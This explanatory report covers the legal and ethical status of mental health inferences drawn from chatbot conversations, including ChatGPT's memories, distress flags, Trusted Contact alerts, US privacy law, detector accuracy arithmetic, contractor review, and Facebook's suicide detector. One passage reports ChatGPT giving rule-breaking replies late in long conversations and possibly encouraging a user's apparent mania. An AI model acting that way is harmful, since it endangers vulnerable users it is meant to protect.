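# Mental health inferences drawn from chatbot conversations: their legal and ethical status

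## What a mental health inference is and which laws could reach it

A mental health inference is a conclusion about a person's psychological state that a system draws from what the person writes, whether or not the person stated it. Companies that run chatbots draw such conclusions to steer people in crisis towards help, to tailor replies to the user, and sometimes to count how many users are in distress. A person who writes about sleeping badly or having a bad week may therefore leave behind information about their mental health that they never stated. Laws that mostly predate these systems determine who may see, keep, sell or demand that information.

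Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the share of US adults who use chatbots for emotional support or advice at 10%. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked a broader question at about the same time and found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29, had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The wording probably explains the difference, since looking up the symptoms of a panic attack would count for KFF but not for Pew. Among people aged 12 to 21, RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share using chatbots for such advice at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Roughly the same share had professional counselling. Of the young people who used chatbots this way, 63% had told no one about it.

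### One message, four records

Suppose someone types into ChatGPT, "I haven't slept in a week and I cry on my commute." OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has published enough about its practices to show part of how it would store this message. The message can produce four different records.

The first is the text itself. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects prompts as "Content", along with log data such as the IP address and the time. An ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, though it may keep text longer for safety or security, or because a subpoena (a legal demand for records or testimony) requires it. Deletion also does not remove text that OpenAI has already separated from the account and used to improve its models, which it does only if the user's settings allow it.

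The second record is a flag, a stored label or score that a system attaches to a message, a conversation or an account. It usually comes from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "possible suicidal intent" or "none". A classifier built to find suicide risk might well label the commute message "none". The message could still matter later, because a question about sleeping tablets that looks ordinary alone looks less ordinary a day after that message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a feature for such cases called "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of risk that a specially trained model writes and that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. They are longer than a label but serve the same purpose. OpenAI limits them to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and keeps them for a limited time.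 In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not stop this use of earlier conversations.

The third record is a lasting note that ChatGPT keeps in the user's profile to use in later replies. For the commute message, it might read "User has trouble sleeping and finds travelling to work distressing." According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores saved memories separately from chats, and deleting the chat does not automatically delete the memory. OpenAI states on another help page that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks.

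*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them for research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and the researchers found no request to remember anything for 96% of them. Of the entries, 52% had psychological content, mostly wishes and goals, though one recorded that a user had felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants. This last figure is rough because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time. Most entries stayed close to what the user had typed, but a similar automated check rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. ChatGPT had concluded from a request for bands like Nirvana that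 the user liked Nirvana, which is harmless enough, but a similar inference from a question about antidepressants would not be harmless.

Finally, the message may add one to an anonymous company statistic, such as the weekly rates of distress that OpenAI published with *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This count is the least dangerous of the four records for the individual. It contains no names, and OpenAI promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. But to produce the count, a company must first classify at least a sample of conversations, which means making inferences about particular people.

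### Disclosure, inference and diagnosis

OpenAI also states in its privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about the user. This is hard to reconcile with safety summaries, unless a note about recent signs of suicide risk records only what happened in a conversation and not a characteristic of the person. That depends on where the line is drawn between disclosure and inference.

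A disclosure is what the user says outright. In the commute message, the user discloses very bad sleep (a full week without any is presumably an exaggeration) and crying on the way to work. Anyone who concludes that the user is depressed, or that the job is to blame, is making an inference. The same words would fit a bereavement or a new baby, and could fit the start of a manic episode, in which people sleep very little and often do not feel tired.

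A clinician makes a diagnosis by questioning the person and comparing the answers with set criteria. For a major depressive episode, the DSM-5, the standard American manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, and the clinician must also rule out causes such as drugs or another illness. The message mentions perhaps two symptoms over one week. An inference involves no such examination, although a database entry reading "depression: likely" looks much like a diagnosis.

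Language models can infer a great deal from a conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) distinguish disclosure from "exposure", which is what a system can recover. They had one language model play 240 users, each with a profile taken from a US health survey and an instruction to treat personal details as private by default. A second model played the chatbot. The researchers then had a model guess 21 attributes from each transcript alone. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and when the model offered a guess about mental health, its first guess was right 74.6% of the time. These numbers are probably too high for real users, because the simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% in a set of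 real counselling transcripts.

The accuracy was also very uneven. The model correctly identified past or present mental health conditions 95% of the time, but how often the person received emotional support only 40% of the time. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, found the same weakness with real people. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviours donated their private Instagram messages, about 2.4 million in all, and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten language models then predicted the answers. They were more accurate about things that happen in messages, such as insults or being blocked, than about how the adolescents felt about their lives. One model found affectionate messages and gave a participant the maximum score of 7 for belonging, although the participant's own answers came to 2. Another counted friends' troubles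 along with the participant's own. The researchers point out that a supportive message shows that somebody offered support, but not that the recipient felt supported. Late-night messaging shows that a person was awake, but not that social media disturbed their sleep.

More text would not fix this, because the archive does not contain feelings the person never expressed. Ding and colleagues suggest that systems report separately what they observed, what they inferred and what remains unestablished. For the commute message, a system would list a report of crying and poor sleep as observed, perhaps "possible depression" as inferred, and most of what a clinician would want to know as unestablished. The researchers have not yet tested such a design.

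A mental health inference can threaten privacy even when it is false. A true inference exposes something the person had kept private, but people act on a label whether or not it is right, so someone can be treated as having a condition they do not have. Geoghegan and Winters (2025), in *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'*, describe data brokers, firms that trade in personal profiles, who sort people under headings such as "likelihood of having anxiety". Brokers have also treated the purchase of plus-size clothing as a sign of depression risk. An insurer that raised its price on that basis would charge customers more even if they were not depressed. Those customers would probably never learn why, and could hardly correct a label they had not seen. A system can also do harm by missing a real risk, because a person at risk whom it labels "none" gets the ordinary reply.

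### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mostly does not determine who may see this information, though many Americans would expect it to. Whether it applies depends on the kind of organisation that holds the information, not the kind of information. HIPAA binds "covered entities", which are health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses (firms that convert health data into standard formats). It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient information for them. HHS, the US health department, explains that anyone else does not have to comply. Even a provider is covered only if it sends information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims, so a therapist who takes only cash may not be covered.

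A clinic that bills insurers electronically is a covered entity under HIPAA. If the user said the sentence about the commute to a psychologist there, HIPAA would equally protect the user's words in the file and the psychologist's guess at what lies behind them.

Whether HIPAA covers a therapy app depends on who hired the developer. Under HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), the developer is not a business associate if a consumer picks the app herself, even if her doctor recommended it or she uses it to send the doctor a summary. If the doctor's practice has contracted with the developer to help manage patients, HIPAA applies. If a developer offers one version through a health plan and another directly to the public, HIPAA covers only the first, as long as the developer keeps the data separate. HHS had diet trackers and blood pressure logs in mind, but the test is the business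 relationship, so it also applies to a chatbot.

Stiefel (2019), in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, came to a similar view of Woebot and Wysa, two early therapy chatbots. Users told them roughly what they would have told a therapist, but the apps were not bound by a therapist's duty of confidentiality. What happens to a user's messages depends largely on the app's own policy. New America's *How AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Are Handling Personal Information* (2024) found that some apps kept data for as little as 15 days and others for as long as ten years. Healthcare Brew reported in 2026 that Ash, a mental health chatbot, now tells new users that it may send their messages to OpenAI and Anthropic to generate replies, under terms that bar both companies from storing the messages or training on them.

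HIPAA does not cover a general chatbot that a consumer uses on their own account, and the head of the American Medical Association told Healthcare Brew that many users may not know this. HIPAA can still apply to other products from the same company. OpenAI, for example, also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and contracts with health care customers as a business associate. But the contract does not cover "improved memory", a feature that builds a running summary from past chats, and OpenAI tells these customers not to enter patients' protected information when using it. HIPAA could therefore protect a hospital's chat but not the lasting summary that ChatGPT draws from it.

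### The laws that remain

Other laws may apply where HIPAA does not. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, so it can hold a company to its privacy promises, though Stiefel objected that it required little more than notice of how the company would use the data. Washington and several other states protect "consumer health data", the health information that organisations outside HIPAA hold, and Washington's statute expressly includes inferred data. In the EU, the GDPR treats data concerning health as "special category data", its most protected class, whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds it. Evidence and surveillance law determines when the police or the opposing side in a lawsuit can obtain the records, and whether a privilege like the one for talks with a therapist keeps them out of court. Insurance law can restrict how an insurer uses an inferred condition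 to set prices or decide whether to offer cover.

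## ChatGPT's distress detection: what is inferred, how accurately, and who sees it

How much these laws matter depends on how many inferences companies draw and what they do with them. OpenAI has described its own practice in some detail. It first trained ChatGPT to respond differently to people in distress. It now also monitors conversations automatically, has staff read some of them, and may alert a parent or a friend.

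### From a message to an alert

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond in a supportive tone. If a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should refer them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. It can do this without recording a flag, because the model only has to respond to the current conversation.

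Classifiers also check ChatGPT's replies, and the system blocks those that break the safety rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. By October 2025 OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, so what a user wrote could determine which model answered.

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that these safeguards sometimes failed. In a long conversation, ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first but give an answer that broke the rules many messages later. Classifiers let some harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. The early safeguards also focused on acute self-harm and left out other crises. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A psychiatrist would think of mania, but ChatGPT might have treated this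 as playful and encouraged the idea with curious questions. Two months later, the company reported extending its work to psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

At that time, OpenAI sent conversations to a small team of human reviewers when it detected a plan to harm someone else. The reviewers could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

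For self-harm, OpenAI has instead built ways to alert someone close to the user. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about signs of acute distress. OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults in February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work*, and began to release it on 7 May.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how the adult version works. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. Trained reviewers then check the case, within an hour if possible. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and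 encouraging them to check in. The message includes nothing from the chat.

OpenAI therefore tells the contact what it inferred about the user but does not share the conversation. This protects many details, such as the name of a violent partner, but the contact still learns the most sensitive conclusion and cannot check it against the conversation. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. ChatGPT also warns the user before any reviewer has looked at the flag, so it might tell someone who had only pasted in a bleak song lyric that a friend could soon be notified.

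Many people who need the feature may never switch it on. In September, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis may have difficulty setting it up.

The latest large change is ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. It added parental alerts about eating disorders. To find teenagers who have not given their age, OpenAI uses a model that estimates age from signals such as hours of activity and topics of conversation. The company's response when it infers that a user is in danger therefore depends on whether it also infers that the user is a child.

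The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the family media organisation Common Sense Media published in October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The testers used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version during many days of testing, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim.

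The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. It inferred this from outside the company, and OpenAI may have other reasons for not sending alerts about new accounts. If the institute is right, a teenager who reaches a crisis in the first week will not trigger an alert, however plainly they describe it, because the system has no record of earlier distress.

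### How many users OpenAI counts

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of distress to ChatGPT in a given week.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
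| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. The company then estimated how often real conversations showed the signs described in the guides. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. It did not say how many conversations it had examined or how often its method was wrong.

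Adding the rows together would count some people more than once, since one person can show several kinds of sign. The two suicide figures also follow different standards, because the message count includes implicit signs and the user count does not. A message saying only that everyone would be better off without the writer might therefore add to the first count but not the second. The 0.15% is not an estimate of how many users have suicidal thoughts, since it leaves out people who only hint at them and people who never mention them to ChatGPT.

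ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited by the Youth AI Safety Institute. At the October 2025 rates, about 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Alongside these percentages, OpenAI published others that measure how well ChatGPT replies. It estimated that an updated model gave undesirable replies 65% to 80% less often in conversations about mental health. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model's replies met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%. Neither figure measures how many people in danger the system finds, or how many of those it flags are really in danger. OpenAI also chose hard cases on purpose, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions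 that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

### How well models recognise suicide risk

A detector's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. A company can usually raise one only by lowering the other. If it sets the classifier to react to vaguer remarks, it will catch more people in danger but also flag more people who were only tired or quoting a poem. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It gave no figure for sensitivity or specificity in the post with its weekly estimates.

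Independent evidence suggests that language models detect explicit statements much better than hints. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes recent pilot studies in which models handled open statements of suicidal intent well but were inconsistent with passive suicidal thoughts, meaning thoughts of death or of not wanting to live without a plan to act on them. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, though not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot took this for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A single example cannot show how common such misses are, but it shows why they happen, since a philosophy student could have written the same words.

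The tests of ChatGPT for Teens come closer to measuring accuracy. After the launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases that warranted it, across the mental health conditions tested. If each missed referral counts as a missed detection, sensitivity would be below 75%. This estimate is rough because the testers wrote the prompts themselves and saw only the replies, and the system might have flagged a conversation internally without mentioning a hotline. None of the 13 or more attempts to trigger a parental alert succeeded. The sample is small but informative, because if each new account had had even a one-in-five chance of triggering an alert, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5%.

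Passive suicidal thoughts are feelings that people often understate or joke about, so the weakness Ding and colleagues found in judging feelings from messages matters here too.

A detector's accuracy also depends on whether its designers want it to identify messages that express suicidal thoughts, writers who really have them, or writers who will go on to attempt suicide. A detector could do the first task very well and still be of little use for the last. The usual standard for the first task is expert opinion, but experts often disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a reply differs from judging a person's risk, but there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement about a stranger's state of mind from a few lines of text.

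Hanson knows of no way to predict intent to self-harm that is highly accurate, works at scale and has been universally validated outside strict clinical settings. Researchers have tried short surveys that people answer several times a day, but these depend on people to keep answering, and researchers disagree about which signals are most predictive.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the condition is rare. As an example, assume that 0.15% of one million users are really at risk, using OpenAI's figure, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The two accuracy figures are hypothetical and probably generous.

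Of the million users, 1,500 are at risk. The detector flags 90% of them, or 1,350, and misses 150. The other 998,500 users are not at risk, but the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985. That makes 11,335 flags in all, of which 1,350 are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

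The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| Prevalence of 0.07%, as for psychosis or mania | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Prevalence of 15%, as a clinic might see | 135,000 | 8,500 | 94% |

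Specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because the false flags come from the very large group of people who are not at risk. Even perfect sensitivity hardly helps. The last row shows why a test that works well in a clinic can do badly on the general public, even though only the people being tested have changed.

When a classifier checks every message, the share of users it wrongly flags can be much larger than the share of messages. Suppose it wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand, and a user sends 100 harmless messages in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. The share of users with a false flag would be lower in practice because errors tend to cluster. Someone writing a crime novel, for example, will set off the same mistake repeatedly.

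The same arithmetic affects OpenAI's weekly estimates. In the example, a company that counted flagged users would report that 1.13% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true figure. If OpenAI's 0.15% were a plain count of users flagged by a detector with a specificity of 99.9%, about two thirds of those counted would be false flags. OpenAI may well have corrected for this or used a stricter method, but it did not explain how it turned flags into an estimate. It warned that with such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

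Human review removes some of the false flags. Suppose that reviewers in the example dismiss nine in ten of the false flags and uphold nine in ten of the true ones. They would then send 1,215 justified alerts and about 1,000 unjustified ones, which raises the positive predictive value from 12% to 55%. But they would have to read the conversations of 11,335 people, of whom 9,985 were never at risk.

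With a billion users a week, the example produces more than 11 million flags, and reviewing them at five minutes each would also keep over 23,000 people busy full time. OpenAI describes the group that handles Trusted Contact alerts as a small team. That feature covers only people who have signed up, which reduces the load, but the company must presumably also set a much higher threshold for review than in the example. Even so, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group assigned to review millions of messages could not keep up. One former member, whom the article calls Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living. A higher threshold also means more missed cases, which might explain why the parental alerts did not go off.

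How many false flags are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If ChatGPT only adds a hotline number to its reply, nine unnecessary numbers for every useful one do little harm. Mistakenly telling a parent that their child may be suicidal could do more harm, especially if the child's problems are at home. Facebook's suicide detector set off an ethical dispute over whether such detection is justified at all years before ChatGPT existed.

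### State laws that require detection

By Hanson's count, nearly a dozen US states have recently passed laws that require operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for directing users to crisis services such as 988. Lawmakers acted after families sued chatbot companies over self-harm and deaths among minors. State attorneys general generally enforce these laws, and in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington individuals can also sue.

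California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot broadly, as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over time. It exempts bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. Character.AI plainly fits this definition. A general assistant such as ChatGPT arguably does too, since many people use it as a confidant.

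Some of the laws require operators to use "evidence-based methods" without explaining what would count. Connecticut's SB 5 instead requires "clinical best practices and expertise", which Hanson considers no clearer. Operators therefore have to meet these standards in a field with little evidence, and won't know whether they have until a regulator or court decides. The laws also set no threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation. An operator that fears a lawsuit over a missed case has good reason to flag too much, because the laws impose no comparable penalty for flagging someone by mistake.

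Most of the laws also require operators to publish or report how many users they referred to crisis services, so that policymakers can see whether the safeguards work. These counts are hard to interpret. In the example above, an operator would report 11,335 referrals when only 1,500 people were at risk. An operator whose chatbot ignored every passive remark would report a number low enough to seem reassuring.

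The duty to detect is also in tension with data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and keep no more personal data than it needs. Hanson argues that operators must analyse conversations closely and retain sensitive data to find people at risk. Oregon's SB 1546 goes further than most laws by covering the "intent" to self-harm, which an operator often has to infer from context. Such an inference can itself count as protected health data under laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy statute, which restrict what companies may do with it. A company may therefore have to justify holding an inference that another law required it to draw.

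Part of this conflict is avoidable, because a chatbot can detect a suicidal remark, show a crisis line number and add one to an anonymous counter without keeping a flag on anybody's account. California's law forbids operators to include personal information in their annual reports, so a counter would be enough for those. The conflict remains when an operator wants to combine signs from several conversations, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, or to show in court that it responded properly on a particular day, because both require it to keep information about the individual.

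To improve a detector, developers would also like to train on real clinical records, which HIPAA protects. One lawful way to use them is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates, but Hanson points out that this often removes context a model needs to learn from. HIPAA also lets developers keep more of the text if an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, but a capable language model may then recognise a person by their phrasing. Under laws such as Vermont's H 814, people can withdraw consent to the use of their sensitive data. If many people who talk to chatbots about their mental health withdraw it, developers will have less data on the people they most need to recognise.

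### Contractors and Project Lily

People other than safety reviewers may also read a conversation about someone's mental health. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. The investigation, *Inside 'Project Lily'*, was based on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

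Project Lily's reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the question and whether it was condescending or flattering or used too many emojis, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises the investigation. Their job is not to find people at risk; separate teams look for threats and self-harm. But because many people use ChatGPT as a therapist or friend, a contractor grading its tone may well read about a stranger's depression.

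The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI first tries to remove personal information with a model called Privacy Filter. The company acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through, particularly in short conversations. OpenAI also warns on its page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Because such a filter targets identifying information, it may remove a name and an employer but leave an account of a breakdown intact.

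The reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they may live. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's memories can include health information, so a contractor could learn things from the summary that aren't in the conversation under review. Several ordinary facts together can also identify a person when no single one would.

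Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI the same month. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegations that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. No court has ruled on these allegations.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer at first, then pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Its policy does state that a limited number of authorised staff and trusted service providers may access content for purposes that include improving its models, and users can opt out of having their chats used for model improvement. In a different privacy suit in August 2026, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented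 because its terms and privacy policy state that it may disclose users' prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). It could make a similar argument about Project Lily. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that few people who read "trusted service providers" expect a contractor to read their conversations. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that they, too, doubted users would imagine this.

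Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats.

In the EU, hiding usernames from the reviewers would not settle whether OpenAI had told users enough. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that a company must tell people who will receive their data when it collects that data. The court judged this duty from the collecting company's point of view, so it doesn't matter whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

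## Facebook's suicide detector and Crisis Text Line: the ethical arguments

Much of the ethical argument about detecting distress in chatbot conversations began with two older services. Facebook started scanning posts for suicide risk in 2017 and referred some cases to the police. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with a commercial spin-off until a public outcry in 2022.

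### Facebook's detector

Several people streamed their suicides on Facebook Live in early 2017. Facebook had relied on users to report worrying posts, and that March it announced that software would look for them too. In November, Rosen (2017) announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the company would extend the system beyond the US, "except in the EU at present". The system had led to more than 100 wellness checks over the previous month, visits in which police or other emergency workers see whether a person is safe. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018.

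Facebook (2018) explained in an engineering post that a simple keyword list had failed because it caught students joking that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. The engineers instead trained a classifier on posts that users had reported and the reviewers' decisions about them. It split each post into short runs of words and gave more weight to runs that were more common in posts reviewers had judged suicidal. Another classifier did the same for comments, since "Tell me where you are" tends to appear under more urgent posts than "I'm here for you". A third model combined these scores with details such as the hour and day of the week. Posts with high scores went to human reviewers, who could show the user a helpline number or, if the danger seemed imminent, contact emergency services.

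Facebook published almost nothing about its suicide detector's accuracy. The engineers conceded that the classifier was "not 100 percent effective" at finding suicidal posts, but gave no rate of misses or false alarms. The company could not easily have calculated one, because it did not track what happened after its calls to the police. It cited privacy as the reason, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, the health law scholar Marks concluded that without data on actual suicides, the system may only have learned to predict what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk.

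The New York Times obtained four police reports on cases in which Facebook had called the police. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, two people had already reported a man who was streaming a suicide attempt, but only Facebook could tell the police where he was, and officers reached him in time. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called nearly an hour after another police department had, and by then the man had no pulse. In Macon, Georgia, officers had already found a teenager when Facebook called about him or her. In Ohio, a woman had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. She told the officer that she had no suicidal thoughts, but he said she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there. This may not have been a false alarm, since a person who intends suicide may well deny it. The four cases cannot give an error rate for the detector,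 because they are so few and some may have started with a user's report.

Facebook's announcement did not explain why it left out the EU. The New York Times attributed the exclusion to data protection laws that restrict the collection of health information. Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021), in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, call the algorithm "banned" in the EU, although Facebook had only announced that it was not launching the algorithm there yet.

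Elsewhere, users could not opt out. Facebook defended itself by saying that it was not practising medicine. "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis," an engineer told Card. A spokeswoman said the company preferred to err on the side of offering help quickly. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Facebook had helped emergency workers reach around 3,500 people in a year, a figure that may include cases that users reported.

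### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line's software also draws inferences from the first messages people send, so that those in most danger reach a volunteer soonest. Messages about wanting to die became "code orange" and moved to the top of the queue, according to Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say*.

In February 2016 Crisis Text Line promised on its website never to allow commercial use of its data ("Never ever ever"). In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, Reierson (2024), a former volunteer whose own words were in the data, traced what happened next. By 29 July 2017 the promise had gone from the site. On 16 November a for-profit company, Loris.ai, was founded, and on 10 January 2018 it received a licence to use transcripts without names or other identifiers. It planned to use them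 to build customer service software. The same person ran both organisations, and the charity held a share in the company. In a post quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, the charity presented this as a new way for non-profits to raise money, by selling their own expertise instead of T-shirts.

The fullest defence of sharing data with Loris is in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), by a board member who later regretted the decision. The charity needed a steady income, and Mashable put its 2017 revenue at only $2.6 million. Insurers and others wanted its data, but the board refused to sell any outright. Loris would receive only scrubbed data under controlled access, and some members hoped that Loris's profits would one day pay for crisis counselling. As boyd saw it, if Loris could teach more people crisis counsellors' skills, fewer people might need a crisis line.

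Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Three days later Crisis Text Line ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line maintained that the data had been secure and anonymous, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020.

### The duty to rescue

The main argument for making such inferences is that it is wrong to ignore a danger one can see. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, test how far this goes. They borrow a definition from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, under which a person who is aware of the facts has a duty to rescue someone else if five conditions hold:

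1. The other person risks serious harm to life, health or another basic interest.
2. The rescuer's action is necessary to prevent it.
3. The action will probably prevent it.
4. The action would not bring significant risks, costs or burdens for the rescuer.
5. The expected benefit to the other person outweighs what the rescuer is likely to lose.

In Halsband and Heinrichs's first example, Alice is crossing a deserted bridge and sees Bob behind the railing. She meets all five conditions, so she must try to talk to him. In their second, Dave runs a maintenance company whose cameras watch bridges for structural damage. If he happens to see someone climb the railing, he must call the emergency services, as anybody must. But he has no duty to install better cameras and pay staff to look for suicidal people all night. Halsband and Heinrichs compare Facebook to Dave. They argue that it must report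 an emergency it becomes aware of but has no duty to search for one, because society cannot expect a private company to bear that cost.

The argument from cost is not very convincing for a company as rich as Facebook. The third condition is a bigger problem, because a company that does not follow up its calls to the police cannot show that the calls probably prevent harm. The definition also compares the burden on the rescuer with the benefit to the person in danger, and leaves out people like the woman in Ohio, if she was telling the truth. Alice could hardly harm anyone by speaking to Bob, but a detector that scans millions of people will flag many who were never at risk.

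Halsband and Heinrichs argue that a company's willingness to go beyond its duty and help, as a generous person might, does not settle whether it is entitled to. Emergency workers are trained and bound by confidentiality, and a company that takes on part of their work should accept similar rules and let outsiders evaluate its algorithm.

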